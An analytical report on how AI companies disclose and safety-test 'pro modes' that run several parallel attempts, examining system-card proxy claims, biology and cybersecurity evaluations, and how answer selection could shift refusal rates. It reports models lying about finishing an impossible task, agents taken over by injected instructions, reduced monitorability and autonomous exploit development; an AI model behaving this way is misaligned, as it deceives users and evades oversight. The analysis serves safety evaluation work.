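This motive became much weaker with GPT-5.6, when OpenAI began to charge the standard rate for pro mode's tokens, so the number of attempts no longer exposes a markup. OpenAI still doesn't publish that number. Pricing may help explain the company's silence about the older pro models, but it can't be the main reason now.

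### Misuse

Google's remark about reverse engineering is the closest any of the four companies has come to citing misuse. For pro modes, the concern makes most sense for a trained selector, because an attacker who knew exactly what it rewards could look for prompts that make it score a harmful attempt above a refusal. Knowing the number of attempts would help far less. People who want better results from an open model, for good or bad purposes, can already use the published methods.

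Eight of the 13 developers in the transparency index, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their model weights from theft, which sets a precedent for careful disclosure. Wan and colleagues argue that a company can publish this much with little or no loss of security. The general design of a pro mode is probably less sensitive than those protections.

### Marketing and a lack of pressure

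A pro mode with its own name, price and benchmark scores looks like a better model, whereas customers may think they could run the same model eight times themselves. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* presents GPT-5.4 Pro as one of two variants and ranks it against other companies' models without mentioning parallel attempts, so a reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had built two models. It is unclear whether OpenAI wants people to think this, and its more recent decisions suggest that it doesn't. Since GPT-5.6, developers have selected pro mode as a setting under the ordinary model name.

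Google and xAI advertise parallel reasoning as an advance. A company that markets it this way may prefer to mention the general idea and leave out details that would make it sound ordinary.

A simpler explanation is that customers don't need the details and nobody else has much power to demand them. Someone who uses a pro mode in a chat window can get a good answer without knowing how many attempts it took. The exceptions fit this explanation. xAI states the number of agents in a product that lets customers choose that number. OpenAI documents how subagents work for developers who have to configure them. Anthropic described its selection procedure in notes to benchmark scores that would otherwise have been misleading.

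Wan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large AI companies in general. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### Which details are worth protecting

These motives apply to some details much more than others. The ratings below are judgments based on how a rival could use each detail, since no company has published its own assessment.

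| Detail | Main use to a rival | Likely cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company stores discarded attempts | Almost none | Very low |
| Number of attempts | Estimating running costs | Low |
| General method, such as a vote or an aggregator | Learning which published method works in a large product | Low to moderate |
| How the company trained its selector or aggregator | Building one with fewer experiments | High |
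| Full text of the attempts | Training data | High |

A rival who knew only that o1 had made 64 attempts at each question could not have told how much a majority vote over them affected its accuracy. In OpenAI's results, the vote produced a large gain on the AIME, but raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0% on the hardest GPQA science questions. On the biology questions, it lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 68.4%.

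The selector is much more valuable. In the programming olympiad, where the system was limited to 50 submissions per problem, careful selection added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the system scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection. It could evidently write much better programs than the ones it picked under the 50-submission limit, so better selection could have added even more points.

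Training for aggregation is valuable for the same reason. Aggarwal and colleagues published a method that roughly tripled a small model's accuracy after aggregation, but they did not show how to do this for a leading commercial model. A company that has worked this out has a reason to keep its method secret.

Disclosing whether a company stores discarded attempts would hardly help its competitors, but it would matter to customers who care about privacy and to anyone investigating a harmful answer. OpenAI's policy on keeping and deleting user data is already clear enough to earn a point in the transparency index, and the company could easily add a sentence about discarded attempts.

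### What the transparency index measures

The index's latest edition, published in December 2025, suggests that companies are becoming less open overall. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford University's CRFM, which helps run the project, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

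The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the researchers made the test harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the 2025 edition covers a different set of companies. xAI, scored for the first time, tied for last place with 14 points. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. OpenAI dropped from 49 to 35, while Google lost six points and Anthropic five. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025.

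The indicator closest to test-time compute is "benchmarked inference". A company earns the point by publishing how much computation and time its model needs for a clearly specified task and hardware. Wan and colleagues gave the point to only two companies, IBM and the business software company Writer. If OpenAI published these figures for both standard and pro mode, outsiders could see how much extra computation pro mode uses, and OpenAI could still keep its selector secret.

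OpenAI did earn the point for "intermediate tokens", which include reasoning tokens. Stanford CRFM accepted OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning, together with its justification for not showing the reasoning in full. By that standard, a company could satisfy an indicator about parallel attempts just by explaining why it keeps them secret, but none of the four has done so.

None of the index's 100 indicators covers the number of attempts or the selector, and its scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for OpenAI was o3. The index therefore can't show whether disclosure about pro modes has risen or fallen. In their own statements, OpenAI has been vaguer about its current pro mode than it was about GPT-5's, while xAI has been more specific about its later multi-agent model than it was about Grok 4 Heavy.

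## What system cards report about pro modes

OpenAI has published few safety test results for its pro modes, though it could do so without revealing how they work. It relies mostly on a *proxy claim*, a statement that safety results for the standard setting can stand in for those of the pro mode. OpenAI made this claim in the GPT-5 system card, omitted it from the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards, and restored it with a qualification for GPT-5.5.

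| Release | Statement about the pro mode | Separate tests of the pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Standard results are "strong proxies" | Biology |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None | None mentioned |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | None | None mentioned |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Standard results are "generally" strong proxies | Biology and one cybersecurity test |
| GPT-5.6, update of August 2026 | None | None mentioned |

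### From o3-pro to GPT-5

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card for safety results, which it had published with o3 in April.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that it did not rerun the tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because that setting is gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, and it had determined that the standard results were "strong proxies". OpenAI says this at the start of the chapter on unwanted behavior, such as deception. For example, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time when testers disabled its browsing tools. If the proxy claim holds, the rate for the pro setting should be roughly the same. This is plausible because both settings use the same model, but it isn't guaranteed.

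OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those evaluations on the pro setting as well. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, rates a model *High* in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A higher level, *Critical*, includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI tested both settings because it judged gpt-5-thinking to be near the High threshold and noted that parallel test-time compute can raise scores on some evaluations. It had already decided to treat the model as High in both settings, so a better pro score would not have changed that rating.

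The text on these evaluations does not give separate pro scores, but OpenAI makes several statements about all the models it tested, from which we can infer limits on the pro scores. The standard scores in the next table come from OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

| Evaluation | gpt-5-thinking, standard | Statement about the tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 41.91% | All above 22.1%, the median expert |
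| Correcting published lab protocols | 36.73% | All below 42%, the median expert |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 74.33% | All above 63% and none above 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 32.75% | gpt-5-thinking is the strongest |

If these statements include the pro setting, it gained at most about five points on the published protocols and six on tacit knowledge. The virology statement doesn't show how large the gain could be, because it gives only a lower limit, which the standard setting had already passed easily. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI doesn't say whether "gpt-5-thinking" refers only to the standard setting.

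In a March 2026 addition to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High capability in biology after all. It cited a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to AI models from several companies, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. OpenAI did not extend its conclusion about GPT-5 to its later, more capable models, and it did not discuss the pro setting.

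The exception for biology did not extend to cybersecurity. OpenAI lists results on its simulated network attacks for o3, ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not for the pro setting. gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI thinks is probably because the larger model's attempts were usually shorter. Test-time compute therefore seems to have affected the results in a domain where OpenAI did not report on the setting that uses the most.

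### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and names two versions, Instant and Thinking. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.2 Pro, which the card does not mention.

The proxy claim may still have applied, since OpenAI presents the document as an update to the GPT-5 card and describes its safety approach as largely the same. If so, the reason for testing the pro setting on biology also still applied. OpenAI again described its models as "on the cusp" of High biological capability, but this time it mentioned no biology tests of that setting.

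The GPT-5.4 card also has "Thinking" in its title and does not mention GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model OpenAI released with its safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, and the Pro version was clearly stronger on at least some tasks, including the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

OpenAI reported more about GPT-5.4 mini than about GPT-5.4's pro mode, though mini is the weaker product. When it launched mini two weeks after the main model, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-5.4 system card with mini's scores on eight capability tests and a long argument for rating it below High in biology. Because the smaller model has different weights, results for the full-size model can't stand in for tests of mini. A pro mode may share its weights with the standard setting, but OpenAI does not say so in the GPT-5.4 card.

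These cards contain a general warning that might cover pro modes. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs or different software around the model could reveal more capability than its tests did. The warning is correct, but customers can't use it to estimate how much more GPT-5.4 Pro can do.

### The claim returns with GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) brings back the proxy claim, with exceptions. OpenAI "generally" treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tests Pro separately "in certain cases", where it judges that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

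The word "generally" is a smaller change than it seems, because OpenAI had already made an exception for biology with GPT-5. Two other changes matter more. The claim has moved from the chapter on unwanted behavior to the introduction, so it now applies to the whole card, including the tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also now gives a rule for exceptions, but does not explain how it decides whether an effect would be material.

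The card has no single list of these cases. The Pro results are spread over the chapter on the Preparedness Framework:

| Evaluation | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level set for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert consensus |
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points |
| Picking out proteins that bind | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
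| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

A fifth evaluation, on security flaws in web applications, also included Pro, but the text describes the result only in words.

### Tacit knowledge

The questions in the first row test knowledge that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. OpenAI created them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published them. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI compares the models' scores with an expert consensus score of 80%, calculated by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

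GPT-5.5 Pro is the only model discussed in this part of the card that scored above the experts. This is easy to miss because OpenAI left Pro out of the chart and reported its score in one sentence underneath, with the note "not pictured". The result is also an exception to the proxy claim, because GPT-5.5's score would have put Pro on the wrong side of the 80% line.

Pro scored 81.67% and the experts scored 80%. According to OpenAI's card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, the test has 60 questions. If it had the same number in April, Pro answered 49 correctly and the experts 48. With so few questions, the margin of error on Pro's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the result doesn't show that Pro knows more than the experts.

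Refusals make Pro's 81.67% harder to interpret. Models sometimes decline to answer these questions, and OpenAI reports scores both with and without counting refusals as successes. GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 65.0% if refusals count as failures, and 83.8% if refusals, partial answers given for safety reasons, and cases of cheating all count as successes. Pro's score appears right after a sentence about scores that exclude refusals, so it probably doesn't count them as successes either. In that case, Pro may have beaten GPT-5.5 because it knew more, refused less often, or both. If Pro's score does count refusals as successes, Pro did no better than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

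The standard score may also depend on parallel attempts. In the appendix to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI labels the metric for this test "cons@32", which normally means the most common answer among 32 attempts. If OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 the same way, the comparison is between a vote over 32 standard attempts and whatever method Pro uses. The result would then suggest that Pro does something better than voting, or that it refuses less. But the Pro score might also be a vote over 32 of Pro's own answers, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it is.

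### Biochemistry

The biochemistry evaluation tests general knowledge through tasks such as predicting the products of a chemical reaction or how a mutation affects a protein's stability. OpenAI considers these skills correlated with biological risk but not a direct contribution to it. It decided in advance that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation.

The 30% jump that would trigger an investigation could mean 30 percentage points or a 30% relative increase. Pro scored 39.26%, which is 8.29 points, or 27%, higher than the older GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97%. It would have needed about 61% to trigger an investigation if the threshold is in percentage points. If the threshold is relative, it would have needed 40.3%, one point more than it scored.

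The card uses the first reading. OpenAI writes the difference between 32.32% and 30.97% as "1.35%" and describes it as well within the threshold. Pro did not reach the threshold under either reading, but under the first, a model could nearly double its score without reaching it.

In its written conclusion, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's improvement as modest and does not mention Pro. In the accompanying table, GPT-5.5 scores 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking on this test, and Pro scores 6.94 points higher than GPT-5.5, a gain about five times as large.

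The comparison was meant to measure added risk over models that people could already use. GPT-5.4 Pro was one of those models, but the card has no score for it. A score of 38%, for example, would mean that GPT-5.5 Pro added very little risk, while a score of 31% would mean that nearly all of the increase was new.

### Protein and DNA design

In the protein test, a model has to work out which of five similar proteins, all designed to attach to the same target, actually attach to it. The model isn't told that only one does. OpenAI gave the models predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser, and set 50% as the level that would raise concern.

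All three scores, including Pro's 0.0%, are lower than guessing could produce. The metric is pass@4, so a model presumably succeeds if any of four attempts is correct. A model that named one protein at random each time would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, which is above the level of concern. The models must usually have answered in some other way, perhaps by naming several proteins or none. The test may therefore measure whether a model guesses the right number of proteins as much as whether it understands them, so the scores are weak evidence about whether extra compute helps Pro do better than GPT-5.5 on this task.

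The DNA test is easier to interpret. Models design DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to particular proteins that help switch genes on and off, and OpenAI counts how often the designs beat those from Ledidi, a free design program. Pro won 16.5% of the 550 tasks and GPT-5.5 won 13.82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are far below OpenAI's 80% threshold for significant capability.

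For GPT-5.6, OpenAI consulted 20 independent experts and its own specialists, then lowered the protein threshold to 30% and raised the DNA threshold to 90%. GPT-5.5 Pro's scores would also be below the new thresholds.

### Cybersecurity

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High but not Critical in cybersecurity. The system card describes four main internal evaluations, and its text reports a Pro result for only one.

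That one is CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit security flaws in real web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, three times each, and measured how often a single run succeeded. It chose this metric because an attacker who succeeds consistently can do more damage and is harder to detect. In the text, OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 86.27%, so there was little room for improvement.

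OpenAI did not run Pro on its *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It explains that GPT-5.5 had already "saturated" them, meaning the scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. This is a good reason, especially because the metric is coverage over 12 attempts, and a pro mode that picked one of 12 attempts by the standard model could at best equal that score.

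GPT-5.5 also left little room for improvement on the *cyber range*, a set of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. The results table has no column for Pro, so it isn't known whether Pro could have passed the scenario GPT-5.5 failed, in which the model has to forge a security certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key.

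OpenAI relied on a harder evaluation, VulnLMP, for its decision about the Critical level. In VulnLMP, models try to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. OpenAI ran it with large amounts of test-time compute and a harness that can run many lines of investigation in parallel for long periods. GPT-5.5 kept some investigations going for days and found credible leads, but it did not produce a complete working attack.

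VulnLMP probably used far more parallel computation than a single Pro request, so its failure is some evidence that Pro isn't at the Critical level either. The evidence is indirect because the VulnLMP harness differs from Pro. OpenAI attributes the failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads to develop, not to a lack of searching. Whether Pro would choose better depends on its selector or aggregator, which OpenAI has not described.

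### Behavior, safeguards and outside tests

All the Pro results in the text measure what the system can do, and the card relies entirely on the proxy claim to cover how it behaves. The tables on forbidden content, image inputs, prompt injection, accidental data deletion and bias list GPT-5.5 and its predecessors but not Pro.

Some of the standard results would matter to Pro customers if they also apply to Pro. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model lied about having finished it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The proxy claim implies a similar rate for Pro.

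OpenAI updated the card on April 24, the day after release, to describe safeguards for offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to developers. One new passage explains how businesses can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole business. Another describes cooperation with customers who do a lot of security work. Neither passage distinguishes Pro from the standard setting.

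The safeguards also include a *conversation monitor*, which checks prompts and generated text about cybersecurity and blocks responses that OpenAI considers too dangerous. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor checks every attempt Pro makes or only the text the customer will see.

Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 before release, but none of the summaries of their work mentions Pro. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two earlier versions that differed slightly from the released model. Applying its findings to Pro requires assuming both that these differences don't matter and that the proxy claim is right.

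The UK AI Security Institute came closest to measuring what extra attempts add. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks with one attempt and 90.5% with five. The second figure is coverage, so achieving it in practice requires a way to recognize a successful attempt. The institute also found that the model's performance was still improving at the limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks.

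### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT and published a system card for them. The card mentions neither pro mode nor ultra. It covers only the August versions, and Codex and ChatGPT Work, where OpenAI offers ultra, kept using the July versions.

According to the card, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning effort, since that is how most people use the models, and its capability evaluations at the highest, "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The results on refusals and the results on dangerous knowledge therefore come from different settings, and neither shows how the models behave at every setting.

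The upper bound is too low for pro mode, because developers can combine pro mode with maximum effort in OpenAI's API. A GPT-5.6 customer can therefore buy more computation than maximum effort alone provides. Later in the same card, OpenAI repeats its usual warning that the evaluations are a lower bound on what the models could do. Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to the effort settings of a single model run and the second to everything that users might build around it. Pro mode falls between the two, because it is more than an effort setting but customers don't have to build it.

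The rule also leaves a gap in safety evaluation. The lowest setting is a sensible choice for estimating what most users experience, but it is the furthest from a pro mode. For GPT-5.5, readers had to assume that a standard answer predicts a Pro answer. For the August version of Sol, they would have to extrapolate from the model's quickest answers to predict how a pro mode would behave.

OpenAI also uses proxies outside pro modes. It took the cybersecurity results for the August models from near-final versions, and it did not repeat its tests of AI self-improvement because Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July release. It also skipped a test of predicting how well modified viruses assemble. Results on two of the three tests for Critical biological capability were already below their thresholds, so under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the outcome. The card gives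 a reason for leaving out a test in each of these cases, but not for pro mode.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a general safeguard that should also cover pro mode. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behavior to "all tool-using inference" in the product's external deployment, which requires significant computation. Taken literally, this would include every attempt in which a pro mode uses a tool, not just the attempt that produces the answer, but would exclude attempts that use no tools. The card also reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that certain kinds of behavior are harder to detect by reading its reasoning.

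### Google's separate card

Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, so readers did not have to rely on results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported in the card that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google sets these thresholds below the capability level it considers dangerous, to allow time to investigate and add safeguards.

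The result applies to the pro mode itself, so it is more direct than anything in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI justifies its proxy claim by noting that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are each the same model in both settings. Google could not have made that argument, because it had trained Deep Think further to use its parallel chains of reasoning.

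## Whether safety results for the standard setting carry over

OpenAI's only support for the proxy claim is that its standard setting and its pro mode use the same model. A fuller argument can be made, but it is stronger for some safety results than for others. A pro mode can change a system's capabilities, what it refuses to do and how it behaves while working, and these may change separately.

### The argument at its strongest

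A model's weights contain both its knowledge and its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and every attempt in a pro mode comes from the same weights as the standard setting. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from the pro mode could therefore, in principle, have got the same answer by asking the standard setting enough times. OpenAI also applies its monitoring and account bans to both settings.

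Customers can build something like a pro mode themselves by, for example, sending a prompt to the standard setting eight times and having the model pick the best answer. According to a reader's comment on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a March 2026 LessWrong post about GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's view is that it can't prevent this, so before it sells a model, it has to be confident that the model is safe inside other people's software, including software written with bad intentions. On this view, if OpenAI is right that the model is safe in those conditions, its own pro mode should add no new danger.

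The argument also assumes that the safety tests covered that kind of software. Testing a model one run at a time doesn't show what eight runs and a good selector can do. If anyone can build a rough pro mode, that is a reason to include one in the tests. OpenAI's version is probably still better than a customer's, because customers can't see the hidden reasoning and don't have whatever selector or aggregator OpenAI uses, so a model that is safe in a customer's software could be more dangerous in OpenAI's.

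### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

In the LessWrong post, Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that GPT-5.4 Pro, for which OpenAI had published no safety results, was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and organizing cyberattacks. They extrapolated this from general benchmarks and had not measured those abilities in GPT-5.4 Pro. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks they compared, once by only 0.1 points. They also thought GPT-5.2 Pro had led on biology tasks with dangerous uses for at least two months without any published safety tests.

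They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI runs classifiers that block dangerous requests. Their concern was partly about forecasting. If the Pro version had turned out to be much better at such tasks, outsiders would have learned that serious risks were closer than they had thought. The proxy claim doesn't address this concern, because it is about whether a release is safe, not how capable the system is.

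After a reader quoted what OpenAI had said about o3-pro, the two authors replied with the similar statement from the GPT-5 card. They also added a prominent correction to their post, saying that Pro "models" were probably just software around the Thinking models, that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had already noticed it. They stood by their recommendation that outsiders test such systems, since the best system is meaningfully more capable than the model alone. In the comments, they suggested replacing the term "SOTA (state of the art) model" with "SOTA system", but were unsure whether the distinction matters for catastrophic misuse. One reader agreed that tests should measure the system. Another argued that only legislation would make companies do the tests, because a company that feels its business is threatened may release a dangerous model anyway.

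The thread also quotes two people who had objected when OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that these documents are called system cards because more than the model matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. By that standard, the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards are acceptable, but the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards are not.

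Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wanted to see o3-pro's scores on the charts, since they were presumably different from o3's. When GPT-5 came out, he argued that OpenAI should run its tests of dangerous capabilities only on the pro setting, except where time is short. For GPT-5.5, however, he accepted OpenAI's use of proxies in most cases and said he would point out the exceptions.

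### Capability

Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 100 questions, and the developer treats a score of 60% or higher as a sign of danger. A model always gets 40 questions right, gets each of another 30 right in half of its attempts, and never gets the last 30. Its standard setting scores 55% on average, which is below the threshold. A pro mode that uses the same weights but makes eight attempts per question will almost always produce at least one right answer to each of the middle 30. With a perfect selector, it would score about 70%, which is above the threshold.

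A selector that picked at random would leave the score at 55%, so the gain depends on how well the system can recognize a right answer. Recognizing one should be easiest in cybersecurity, where running an attack shows whether it works. In biology, the equivalent check is a laboratory experiment, so a pro mode has to rely on a model's judgment.

A higher score matters most when it changes which safeguards apply. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the safeguards for that level were in place whether or not their Pro versions were more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This caution makes the proxy claim safer, because an untested gain is then a problem only if it takes the system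 to the next threshold.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology and below the High threshold in AI self-improvement. The Next Web (2026) reported at its launch that paid subscribers would get a Pro version. Astra came closest to a Critical biology threshold on a test of predicting which altered virus shells package their contents well. It scored 0.528, and the threshold was 0.600. The score measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one. Averaging predictions from several attempts often improves such a ranking because some of the errors cancel out, so a pro mode might get closer to the threshold. Astra was much further from the thresholds on the other three tests, and OpenAI weighs all the evidence before it changes a rating.

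OpenAI tested Astra's cybersecurity abilities with far more parallel computation than a standard request uses, running it at the ultra setting with up to 64 subagents. It asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and strengthened its safeguards accordingly.

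Capability results carry over better from a strong setting to a weak one than the other way round. If 64 agents working together can't complete an attack, a single agent almost certainly can't either, but 64 agents might succeed where one fails. A developer that wants to test only one setting for dangerous capabilities should therefore choose the strongest.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to requiring this. Its evaluations are meant to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". They should also use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, and the best available *scaffolds* (software built around the model). OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 describe pro as a "setting", so on a plain reading the rule covers pro.

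OpenAI could reply that its safety tests are meant to estimate what attackers can achieve, and that its own test software does this at least as well as a pro mode. That is plausible for the cybersecurity tests that let many lines of investigation run for days, but harder to judge for biology. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI mentions trying scaffolding and different prompts "where relevant", but doesn't show whether the result was stronger than Pro. At least one of its biology scores for the GPT-5.4 family appears to be a vote over 32 attempts, which is already a form of parallel test-time compute.

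The framework also leaves some doubt about whether a pro mode needs its own assessment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model. A pro mode might count as such a change, but only if the earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples of these changes include letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

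OpenAI can therefore leave a pro mode out of its tests without clearly breaking its own rules. But in the framework, it promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind its release decision for major deployments. A sentence explaining why GPT-5.4 Pro did not need separate tests would have been consistent with that promise.

The rule on settings dates from April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI complies with new laws in California and the European Union, describes the 2025 framework as still the foundation of the company's approach. Both frameworks treat any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A lower bound can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, so under the newer framework OpenAI adds safety margins when deciding whether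 a risk is acceptable. The proxy claim holds only if the margin is larger than the gain from the pro mode, which outsiders can't check without a score for that mode.

### Refusals

More computation should generally make a system more capable, or at least no less capable, but it could make refusals either more or less frequent. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a certain kind of dangerous request in 5% of attempts and refuses otherwise. A pro mode makes eight independent attempts and returns one of them.

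If it picks one at random, the customer gets an unsafe answer 5% of the time, exactly as in the standard setting. If it always prefers an unsafe answer to a refusal, one unsafe attempt is enough, so the rate is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

If it always prefers a refusal, all eight attempts must be unsafe, and the rate is

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.000000004%

A less extreme selector would also change the rate. If it is three times as likely to pick any given unsafe attempt as any given refusal, the rate rises to 11%, and if it favors refusals by the same factor, the rate falls to 2%. The standard setting's 5% is compatible with any of these results, so the proxy claim depends on the selector, which OpenAI has not described.

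These figures assume that every attempt has the same 5% chance of being unsafe, regardless of the prompt or the other attempts. Real attempts at the same prompt are likely to be more alike, because the wording of a request strongly affects whether a model refuses it. The table compares independent attempts with two other cases that also average 5%. In one, the model is unsafe in half of its attempts on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. In the other, all eight attempts at a prompt turn out the same way.

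| How the system picks one of eight attempts | Independent attempts | Unsafe half the time on a tenth of prompts | Attempts always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an unsafe one, if there is one | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| Favors unsafe ones 3 to 1 | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| At random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Favors refusals 3 to 1 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Always a refusal, if there is one | nearly 0% | 0.04% | 5% |

The more alike the attempts are, the less the selector matters and the better the standard result predicts the pro result. OpenAI could let readers tell which column is closest to reality by running the standard setting several times on each prompt and reporting how often the attempts disagree about refusing. It would not have to reveal anything about its selector.

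OpenAI already reports some results over repeated attempts to measure how well a model resists persistent attackers. The security company Gray Swan tested how often instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over an agent. According to OpenAI, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for a single attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. A pro mode with 15 attempts would reach the 8.5% and 27.0% rates only if it returned an attempt that had been taken over whenever there was one. The comparison is rough because an attacker can change the attack between attempts, while a pro mode's attempts all start from the same prompt.

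Whether a real selector tends to pick refusals or unsafe answers depends on its training. A scoring model that rewards complete, useful answers might rank a detailed unsafe answer above a refusal, while one that also penalizes unsafe content would rank the refusal higher. If the system can vote on open-ended answers at all, the vote will probably favor refusals, because they resemble one another more than the unsafe answers do.

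An aggregator is harder to predict because it is another run of a model trained to refuse. In the example with independent attempts, it would receive at least one unsafe attempt 34% of the time. Assuming it never produces an unsafe answer when given eight refusals, the pro mode would be less safe than the standard setting only if the aggregator passed on unsafe material in more than about 15% of those cases. A well-trained model might do so much less often, but having an attempt that already complied in its input might also make it more likely to comply.

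Buvanesh and colleagues saw this kind of copying with failed tool calls, which spread through the pool of attempts unless the system discarded those with low scores. An unsafe answer might also spread or disappear, depending on its score.

Refusals can also distort measurements of capability, and may have done so for GPT-5.5 Pro's score on practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63% on the same test, or 90% if every refusal counts as a success, which is a wider gap than GPT-5.5 Pro's. Such distortion is a good reason for the framework's rule about testing a version that rarely refuses.

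### Behavior

Selection can affect honesty in the same way. GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. If a pro mode made eight independent attempts at that task and its selector chose reports of success over admissions of failure, it would return a lie 94% of the time. A selector that tested the code would be much less likely to accept a false report, and an aggregator might discount claims of success when most of the attempts reported that the task was impossible. The published rate for the standard setting doesn't show which of these cases applies to GPT-5.5 Pro.

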